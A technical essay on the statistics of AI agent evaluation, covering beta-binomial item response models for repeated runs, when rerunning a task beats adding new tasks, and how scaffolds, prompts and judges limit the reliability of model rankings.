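**One option is to combine an agent's runs on a task into a single response.** Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted item response models to published results on four coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents had several attempts at each task, they counted a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. This is simple, but the model then predicts whether an agent will succeed in at least half of its attempts, not whether it will succeed in a single run. An agent with a 73% chance of success in a single run has an 88% chance of succeeding in at least three of five independent runs. On the Rasch scale, this places the agent's ability two units above the task's difficulty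 instead of one. Abilities and difficulties estimated from majorities are therefore spread too widely to predict single runs.

Taking the average, S/R, avoids this distortion. If every agent-task pair has the same number of runs, the most likely abilities and difficulties are the same as if each run counted separately. But the usual standard errors are then calculated as if the R runs were one observation, so they don't reflect how averaging reduces run noise.

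A binomial count treats each run as a separate observation with success probability q_i. Ge and colleagues also tried this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, assuming that attempts by a given agent on a given task are independent and that each succeeds with the probability the model predicts. The binomial version therefore does not allow for interaction. When they used it to predict the difficulty of new tasks, they reached the same conclusions as with majorities, so the choice may matter little for that purpose. It matters more for standard errors, which the binomial version makes too small if there is interaction.

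**Use a beta-binomial count.** Suppose the success probabilities of equally able agents on task i follow a beta distribution with mean q_i and concentration κ. Their variance is then

q_i(1−q_i)/(κ+1)

Each agent draws one p_i from this distribution and keeps it for all R runs, which are otherwise independent. Averaging the binomial probabilities over the possible values of p_i gives

Pr(S) = C(R, S) × B(κq_i + S, κ(1−q_i) + R − S) / B(κq_i, κ(1−q_i))

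where B is the beta function. This is the standard beta-binomial distribution. When κ is very large, every p_i is close to q_i and the distribution becomes binomial. When κ is close to zero, nearly every agent always succeeds or always fails.

The next table shows the possible results of five runs on a task with q_i = 0.5.

| Result of five runs | Binomial | κ = 3 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6% | 26% | 66% |
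| One different from the other four | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Split three to two | 63% | 39% | 15% |

After accounting for ability and difficulty, the correlation between two runs by the same agent on the same task is 1/(κ+1). This resembles the intraclass correlation (ICC), but the ICC also includes differences in difficulty between tasks. An agent can therefore have a high ICC with very little interaction between agent and task, if the tasks it always fails are the hardest ones.

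Statisticians call the extra spread in the counts overdispersion. The derivation above assumes that runs don't influence each other, so the extra spread arises because agents with the same ability have different chances of success on the same task. Overdispersion may therefore mean that a single ability scale fits the agents poorly.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use the same derivation for a single AI system, with a separate success probability for each question and independent attempts. They fitted beta distributions to five attempts per question and used them to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for predictions from the raw success rates. This supports using a beta distribution to describe how one model's chances of success vary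 between questions, but it is not direct evidence about how equally able agents vary on one question.

Dependent runs can produce exactly the same beta-binomial distribution. This happens if all agents start with the same chance of success, q_i, but each success makes the next one more likely, so that after S successes in m runs the chance is (κq_i + S)/(κ + m). An evaluator can't rule out such dependence from the counts alone, but can make it unlikely by turning off caching, starting each run in a clean environment and spreading the runs over several days.

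### What repeated runs have revealed

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) compares the binomial and beta-binomial versions of the Rasch model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both benchmarks much better. The two versions ranked the agents almost the same way (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. An evaluator who used those methods would often get the right order but be too confident about small differences between agents.

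The security benchmark *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It tested whether language models could rediscover 95 software vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found in real projects. The researchers ran ten fairly small or inexpensive models in a fixed scanning program, with and without a background briefing, repeating each combination four times on every vulnerability. This gave 7,600 runs, grouped into 1,900 counts of successes out of four.

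They compared four item response models by how well each predicted counts left out of the fit. Each model's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to those counts.

| Model | Score relative to the best | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | 0 | – |
| Two-parameter, beta-binomial | −5.6 | 6.3 |
| Two-parameter, binomial | −110.4 | 21.1 |
| Rasch, binomial | −155.0 | 21.4 |

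The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one, a difference of more than seven standard errors. The advantage is 0.08 points per count, so the beta-binomial model gave the actual result about 8% more probability on average.

Adding a discrimination parameter for each vulnerability improved the binomial model by 45 points but didn't improve the beta-binomial model. Under the binomial model, some vulnerabilities may have seemed to separate strong scanners from weak ones unusually well or badly only because the model had no other way to fit the interaction.

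In Simecek and colleagues' formula, a smaller κ means that repeated runs agree more, because two runs give different results with probability 2q_i(1−q_i) × κ/(κ+1), which falls as κ gets smaller. At one point they mistakenly write that a smaller κ means repeated runs agree less than independent coin flips would. Their conclusion that repeated runs are more correlated than the binomial model allows is correct.

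The benchmark also allows a check that doesn't depend on the beta distribution. In the Rasch model, the agent with the highest ability has the highest chance of success on every task. If runs are independent and there is no interaction, four runs of the strongest agent should find at least as many vulnerabilities as one run from each of the top four. Four runs of the strongest agent, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65, while one run from each of the top four found 68 on average. The gap is small and could be partly chance, but it is what we would expect if different agents repeatedly miss different vulnerabilities.

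Run noise was also large. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once in four runs, it missed that vulnerability in at least one other run. Reruns were therefore informative on this benchmark, though less than the binomial model implies.

### Misfit that single runs hide

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, show how repeated runs expose a poorly fitting scale. They tested nine language models on 500 prompts in each of four categories: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to abandon a correct answer. They ran each model up to 40 times on each prompt and fitted a binomial Rasch model to each category. The models responded to prompts rather than acting as agents.

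A common test of fit squares the difference between the observed and predicted results, then divides by the model's predicted variance. The average should be about 1, and test developers often accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 80%. With 40 runs, the expected value of the statistic is about 15, so the error is obvious. With one run, the expected value is exactly 1, the same as if the prediction were right. This is because the squared difference between the result and the prediction is 0.25 whether the run succeeds or fails, which equals the variance the model predicts. Wang and colleagues give 1.36 for the single-run case, but this is an approximation, and the exact value supports their point even more strongly.

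Their data show the same contrast. On the instruction-following prompts, the single-run version of the statistic averaged 1.01, which looks like an almost perfect fit. But when they hid a tenth of the model-prompt pairs and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 26 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 points in the other categories. Chance variation in 40 runs accounts for at most 8 points, and removing it leaves typical errors of 21 to 25 points.

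If interaction caused all of the remaining error, κ would be no more than about 3 to 5. The true value may be somewhat higher, because part of the error comes from estimating the prompts' difficulties with only nine models. These figures are for prompts, and κ could be quite different for agents.

Adding a discrimination parameter for each prompt made the predictions for hidden pairs worse in all four categories, and giving each model two or three separate abilities made them much worse. Nine models provided too little data to estimate so many parameters. The beta-binomial model needs only one additional parameter because it accounts for the size of the interaction without explaining it.

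As in Buran and Čadek's study, the order of the prompts by difficulty was more reliable than the stated precision of the difficulty estimates. Wang and colleagues removed each of the nine models in turn and re-estimated the difficulties. The order barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, but the typical estimate moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as it would have if the Rasch model were correct and run noise were the only source of error.

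### Using probabilities instead of reruns

If a language model has to answer a multiple-choice question immediately, and the service reports the probability of each option, an evaluator can estimate the model's chance of a correct answer without rerunning it. The probability of the correct option is close to a direct measurement of p_i. Takayama and Shimizu combine such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong results in one two-parameter item response model. They assume that both kinds of response have the same expected value for a given ability, difficulty and discrimination.

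In simulations, a model's probabilities were much more informative than its right-or-wrong results. When the data started with right-or-wrong results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more gave slightly more accurate estimates of difficulty and discrimination than adding right-or-wrong results from another 100. The simulations probably overstate this advantage because they didn't include lasting interactions, which make a particular model unusually good or bad at a particular question. Probabilities remove run noise but not these interactions.

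More data could also make the estimates worse. When Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models with probabilities and added models with right-or-wrong results, the errors grew at first, because the method gave the noisier observations the same weight as the precise ones. Similarly, if one agent has 40 runs on a task and another has one, a binomial model gives the first agent's results 40 times the weight. With κ = 3, they should get less than four times the weight.

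The researchers then applied the method to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards. Twenty-two of the models had both right-or-wrong results and probabilities, and the right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates. Most of this shift seems to come from temperature. The right-or-wrong results came from runs at temperature 0, where a model that gives the correct option a 60% chance will almost always choose it. Results obtained at different temperatures may not belong on the same scale.

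Evaluators can't use this shortcut for agents, because the probability of a single token doesn't give the probability of completing a task with dozens of steps. Even a question-answering model has no simple probability for its final answer if it reasons first.

To calculate the standard error of an ability, Takayama and Shimizu group the responses by question and allow responses within each group to be correlated. An evaluator with repeated agent runs can use this part of the method by grouping the runs by task. This accounts for interaction without an estimate of κ, but it needs a reasonably large number of tasks.

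### Choosing the next run in an adaptive test

An adaptive test uses the results so far to choose the next task. In the Rasch model, one run on task i provides q_i(1−q_i) units of information about the agent's ability, where q_i is the predicted chance of success. This information is highest when q_i is 0.5. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Forty runs on tasks where q_i is 0.5 provide 40 × 0.25 = 10 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.32.

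Ge and colleagues tested this approach on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents left out of the original fit. Before each agent attempted any tasks, they estimated its ability from the results of other agents with the same model or the same scaffold. These estimates were off by 0.79 units on average. Without them, an evaluator choosing tasks at random needed about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the methods were almost equally accurate. The test could not give an agent the same task twice.

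If an adaptive test allowed reruns, a rerun would count exactly as much under the plain Rasch model as a new task of equal difficulty. Suppose the agent's predicted chance of success is 50% on one task and 51% on the next best. A program that maximises information would keep choosing the first task for as long as the estimated ability stayed close to its difficulty. The program could then report a very precise ability estimate even though the agent had attempted only one task.

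With interaction, reruns lose value. Since two runs on the same task have a correlation of 1/(κ+1), the earlier formula for correlated runs applies, and R runs on one task are worth about

R/(1 + (R−1)/(κ+1))

runs on different tasks of equal difficulty. With κ = 3, five runs are worth 2.5. This calculation uses only the average of the runs, but the full beta-binomial distribution gives almost the same answer, 2.51 for a task with a predicted chance of 50%. However many times the agent repeats the task, the runs are never worth more than κ+1 new tasks.

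| κ | Value of a second run | Value of five runs | Value of unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.7 | 11 |
| No interaction | 1 | 5 | no limit |

Suppose an evaluator runs eight well-matched tasks five times each. The binomial model gives a standard error of 0.32 for the agent's ability, the same as for 40 different tasks run once each. With κ = 3, the correct figure is 0.45, so the reported confidence interval is about 30% too narrow.

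Wang and colleagues' adaptive test may have had this problem. It chose prompts in the same way, using a binomial Rasch model with up to 40 runs per prompt. For new models within the range of the original nine, its ability estimates differed from those based on all the prompts by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average, depending on the category. In the binomial model, just ten well-matched prompts with 40 runs each would give a standard error of 0.10, but with κ = 3 it would be 0.33.

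### A rule for rerunning a task

The value of a rerun depends on how often the agent has already attempted the task. After R runs, one more run on task i adds information of about

q_i(1−q_i) × κ(κ+1)/((κ+R)(κ+R+1))

while a first run on a new task adds its own q(1−q). If both runs cost the same and starting a new task costs nothing extra, the evaluator should choose whichever adds more.

A new task usually adds more information than a rerun. With κ = 3, a second run on a perfectly matched task adds 0.15 units of information. A new task adds more than that whenever its predicted chance of success is between 18% and 82%. The range is 9% to 91% if κ is 1, and 30% to 70% if κ is 10. A rerun is the better choice only when the remaining tasks are much too easy or much too hard for the agent. This can happen with a very strong agent that has already attempted the few tasks near its level.

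Starting a new task usually has its own cost, c_task, on top of the cost of a run, c_run. If the tasks are equally well matched to the agent, the most information per dollar comes from running each one

R* = √(κ c_task/c_run)

times. This has the same form as the cost formula for average success rates, with κ in place of σ_w²/σ_b². Going from R runs to R+1 is worthwhile only if

c_task/c_run > R(R+1)/κ

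With κ = 3, a second run on each task is worthwhile if the set-up costs more than two thirds as much as a run. A third run is worthwhile if the set-up costs more than two runs, and a fifth run if it costs more than about seven.

On an existing benchmark, set-up may mean only downloading files and starting a container. If that costs $0.30 and a run costs $1.50, one run per task is best. If the evaluator has to write a new task near the agent's level for $200, R* is 20. If the evaluator will use that task for 20 agents, R* falls to between four and five. The cost of a new task should also include running other agents on it, since the evaluator needs to know the task's difficulty before using it to measure ability.

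These rules follow from the beta-binomial model, but we lack evidence that they work for agents. Ge and colleagues' adaptive test never repeated a task, and Wang and colleagues planned the same number of runs for every prompt they used. Buran and Čadek say that overdispersion affects adaptive evaluation, which is consistent with the rules but doesn't test them. A direct test would need many runs of each agent on each task, across a large set of agents and tasks. Researchers could then replay adaptive tests with and without reruns on the same budget, and compare the resulting ability estimates with those based on all the data.

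### Difficulties estimated from single runs

An adaptive test needs task difficulties, which usually come from other agents' published results. Many of those results contain only one run per agent and task. Single runs don't bias the difficulties, because each run has a success probability of q_i on average, with or without interaction. The number of agents limits how precise the difficulties are. If every agent is well matched to a task, the standard error of its difficulty is 2 divided by the square root of the number of agents, or 0.37 with 30 agents and 0.20 with 100.

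Rerunning the same agents is a poor substitute for adding more of them. For nine agents with 40 runs each on a task, 360 runs in total, the binomial model gives a standard error of 0.11 for the task's difficulty. With κ = 3, the standard error is about 0.35, the same as for 33 agents with one run each. Takayama and Shimizu similarly note that repeated queries to language models may reduce noise but don't create new independent respondents. Related agents may not be independent either, since thirty agents built on five models could share many strengths and weaknesses.

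To save runs on uninformative prompts, Wang and colleagues first ran each of the nine models 14 times per prompt, and completed the other 26 runs only if at least one model had both succeeded and failed. This saved 15% of the runs on average. With κ = 3, stopping at 14 runs on every prompt would have saved 65% and reduced the information about difficulty by only about 12%. The extra runs were still useful for measuring misfit.

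Errors in the estimated difficulties make reruns slightly less valuable. If a task is harder than estimated, every rerun repeats the same error, while errors on different tasks tend to cancel. With difficulties estimated from 30 agents and κ = 3, five runs on a task would be worth about 2.3 new tasks instead of 2.5. Interaction is the bigger problem unless very few agents have attempted the tasks.

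The main limitation of single-run data is that they can't provide κ, so an evaluator has no basis for deciding how much a rerun is worth. As with the ICC, the evaluator can get a rough estimate by running a random sample of agent-task pairs twice and counting disagreements. Without interaction, the expected number is the sum of 2q_i(1−q_i) over the pairs. If r is the observed number divided by the expected one, then

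κ ≈ r/(1−r)

Suppose 200 pairs all have predicted chances near 50%, so the expected number with different results is 100. If 75 pairs differ, r is 0.75 and κ is about 3. One standard error either way puts κ between roughly 2 and 4.5, which makes a second run worth between 0.5 and 0.7 of a new task. That range is precise enough for most decisions.

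## Ranking agents: errors that neither more tasks nor more runs remove

So far, an agent has meant one model in one scaffold. People who read leaderboards often want to compare the models themselves. If an evaluator tests every model in only one scaffold, some models may lead because that scaffold suits them, and neither more tasks nor more runs will correct the ranking.

Generalizability theory deals with several sources of error at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963 for educational and psychological tests. An evaluator first decides what to rank and lists the conditions that could have been different, such as the tasks, scaffolds or judges. The evaluator then uses a pilot to estimate how much variance comes from each condition and each combination of conditions. To predict the error of a planned evaluation, the evaluator divides each variance by the number of corresponding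 conditions or combinations that the evaluation will average over. The formula σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR) for the error variance of an average success rate is a simple example.

### The terms of a ranking error

Suppose an evaluator runs several models on the same n tasks in the same H scaffolds, with R runs of each combination. The error in a model's score, relative to the other models, has variance

σ_mt²/n + σ_ms²/H + σ_mts²/(nH) + σ_w²/(nHR)

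The first term arises because models have different strengths, so any choice of tasks favours some of them. The second arises because a scaffold can suit one model better than another. The third covers effects that are specific to one model on one task in one scaffold and persist across runs, and the last is run-to-run variation.

| Purchase | σ_mt²/n | σ_ms²/H | σ_mts²/(nH) | σ_w²/(nHR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
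| More runs | same | same | same | smaller |
| More tasks | smaller | same | smaller | smaller |
| More scaffolds | same | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Task difficulty and the general quality of a scaffold don't appear in the formula because they raise or lower every model's score equally. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example from tau-bench, in which three models attempted the same 15 tasks once in each of four scaffolds. With a scaffold called ReAct instead of a tool-calling one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each solved three fewer tasks and GPT-4o solved four fewer, so the scores fell sharply but the order barely changed. A scaffold that shows the model worked examples widened Sonnet's lead over Haiku from one task to three. Only changes like this, which affect some models more than others, can alter a ranking. With 15 runs per score,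 however, luck could easily explain a difference of two tasks.

The purpose of the ranking determines which terms count as error. A company choosing a complete agent wants a model that suits its scaffold, so the variance σ_ms² is part of what it wants to measure. An evaluator who needs the score itself, say to check whether a model exceeds 60%, has to add task difficulty and scaffold quality back into the error.

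Reliability is the variance of the true differences between models, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It equals the squared correlation between measured and true scores, so a reliability of 0.75 means a correlation of 0.87.

### Twenty-two agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied this theory to 22 benchmarks and about 30,900 runs. Nearly all the runs came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks came from Harbor-Index, a small collection of hard agent tasks. The table shows their reliability estimates for the nine larger benchmarks.

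| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
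| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The leaderboard ranks complete agents very reliably, but on most benchmarks it ranks the underlying models poorly. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and by less than 0.01 on four of the nine benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues could not measure the value of reruns, because the leaderboard rarely had repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task. Their analysis therefore uses a single term for both run noise and lasting effects specific to one combination of the three. Unlimited tasks would still remove all the error that unlimited reruns could remove and more, so reruns can't add more than 0.10 either.

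The published figures for models match the formula with H = 1, the case where a leaderboard tests every model in one scaffold. By the same formula, adding a second scaffold on GAIA would raise the reliability from 0.32 to about 0.48.

### Nine hundred runs per model

A model can be unusually good at one benchmark, which adds another source of error to a ranking meant to cover many kinds of agent work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

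Their average variance estimates let us compare other designs. On their log-odds scale, the variance between models is 0.61. The variance is 0.27 for model-by-benchmark effects, 0.13 for model-by-scaffold effects, 0.30 for effects specific to a model, benchmark and scaffold, and 0.77 for model-by-task effects. The remaining term is 3.29. Dividing each by the number of conditions sampled gives the following reliabilities for 900 runs per model.

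| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Scaffolds | Runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 0.45–0.46 |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |

With one benchmark and one scaffold, it hardly matters whether the evaluator runs 900 tasks once each or 90 tasks ten times each. The figure for ten runs is a small range because we don't know exactly how much of the last term is run noise.

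Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. In a separate check, Hardy and colleagues drew 15 random tasks per benchmark and repeated the draw 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, though the full ranking may itself be wrong. Their estimates of model ability also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did. The mean rank correlations were 0.79 and 0.46, respectively, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

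### Prompts and judges

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds terms for prompt wording and choice of judge. One experiment compared ways to spend a fixed number of model calls on 200 MMLU questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from a pilot of 30 questions. If the reruns added almost no information, the expected ratio would be about √3, or 1.7, because they leave enough calls for only a third as many questions. The planned allocation used new questions until they ran out, then added new prompt wordings. At large budgets, its error was about half that of asking every question once with a single wording.

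Messing also studied 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses language models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Run-to-run variation accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

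The most relevant result for agents comes from a reanalysis of 22,198 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six scaffolds. The leaderboard's confidence intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also account for the choice of tasks and scaffolds separate none. Messing estimates that model-by-scaffold effects have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in one scaffold, these effects alone give the difference a margin of error of ±9.7 points, which falls to ±4.0 with six scaffolds. A developer who claims only that one model beats another in a particular scaffold can leave this error out.

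### A limit on what more questions can buy

Judges create the same kind of limit as scaffolds. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed about 350,000 judgments of answers from 14 models, each tested with three prompts. Nine judges scored answers to four sets of questions, rating each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. On the first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned a stored copy of the judge's earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent until Anand found the problem.

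With a single judge, reliability can't exceed σ_m²/(σ_m² + σ_mj²), where σ_mj² measures how much judges differ in the systems they favour. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, this limit was 0.60. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

The planning formula also gives the best split between questions and judges, or between tasks and scaffolds. Suppose an evaluator can afford B runs per model and each costs the same. As for an average success rate, R should be 1. The error is then smallest when

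H* = √(σ_ms² B/σ_mt²)

For judges, σ_mj² replaces σ_ms² in the formula. With the MT-Bench variances, the optimum is 3.5 judges for 120 judgments, 6.1 for 360 and 10.5 for 1,080. Anand searched over whole-number designs and found optima of 4, 6 and 10 judges, with one run at every budget. The formula ignores the cost of setting up another scaffold or judge. Including that cost would lower H*.

### The objection that the samples are too small

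These projections treat scaffolds and judges as random samples from a larger population, and the samples are tiny. Hardy and colleagues had two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. Many were built for a particular benchmark, and the leaderboard paired them with a general-purpose scaffold, so two ordinary scaffolds might differ less than these pairs did.

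The estimates are correspondingly imprecise. For the standard deviation of model-by-scaffold effects, Hardy and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.61. In the design with nine benchmarks, 100 tasks from each and one scaffold, that uncertainty alone means the reliability could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.90. An estimate based on three judges is even less precise. If judges' average scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the variance between judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Messing's 43.8% is therefore good evidence that the choice among those three judges mattered, but weak evidence of how much the choice would matter in other panels.

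Many runs don't help when there are few conditions. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompting and three scaffolds. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was only 0.25 (95% interval 0 to 0.88). Scaffolds explained just 0.5% of the variance on average, yet the same scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score on one benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

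The limit also depends on which judges or scaffolds an evaluator counts as reasonable choices. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. With only the six current models, the limit for MT-Bench rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 falls from 25 to 5. Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.99 in a smaller test with different questions. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so the evaluator has to present each pair in both orders.

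The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact projections, including the 0.75 for nine benchmarks. It doesn't affect the conclusion that adding tasks or runs leaves σ_ms²/H unchanged, because that follows from the formula whatever the size of σ_ms². Evaluators therefore need to measure that variance for their own models and scaffolds.

### When "runs or tasks" is the wrong question

A pilot with a second scaffold can provide a rough estimate. The evaluator runs several models once on the same n tasks in both scaffolds and calculates how much each model's score changes. If V is the variance of these changes across models, then

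σ_ms² ≈ V/2 − σ_w²/n

This estimate is slightly too high if particular combinations of model, scaffold and task have lasting effects of their own. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 6 points across ten models, with 100 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.08. Half the variance of the changes is 6²/2 = 18 squared percentage points, and the within-task variance contributes 0.08/100, or 8 squared percentage points. σ_ms² is therefore about 18 − 8 = 10, so the model-by-scaffold effects have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

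Suppose the evaluator wants to compare two of the models. Each has a between-task variance of 0.15, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. With 100 tasks, one scaffold and one run per task, the standard error of the difference is 6.2 points. The evaluator has the budget for another 100 runs per model.

| Use of the extra runs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
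| Rerun the same tasks | 5.6 points |
| Run 100 new tasks | 5.4 points |
| Run the same tasks in a second scaffold | 4.6 points |

Choosing between reruns and new tasks changes the standard error by 0.2 points, while adding a second scaffold makes it about a point lower than either would. An evaluator comparing models in general should therefore add a scaffold before deciding between runs and tasks. If the evaluator is choosing an agent for a product that will use only the first scaffold, runs in a second one don't help, and the budget should be divided between runs and tasks in the first.
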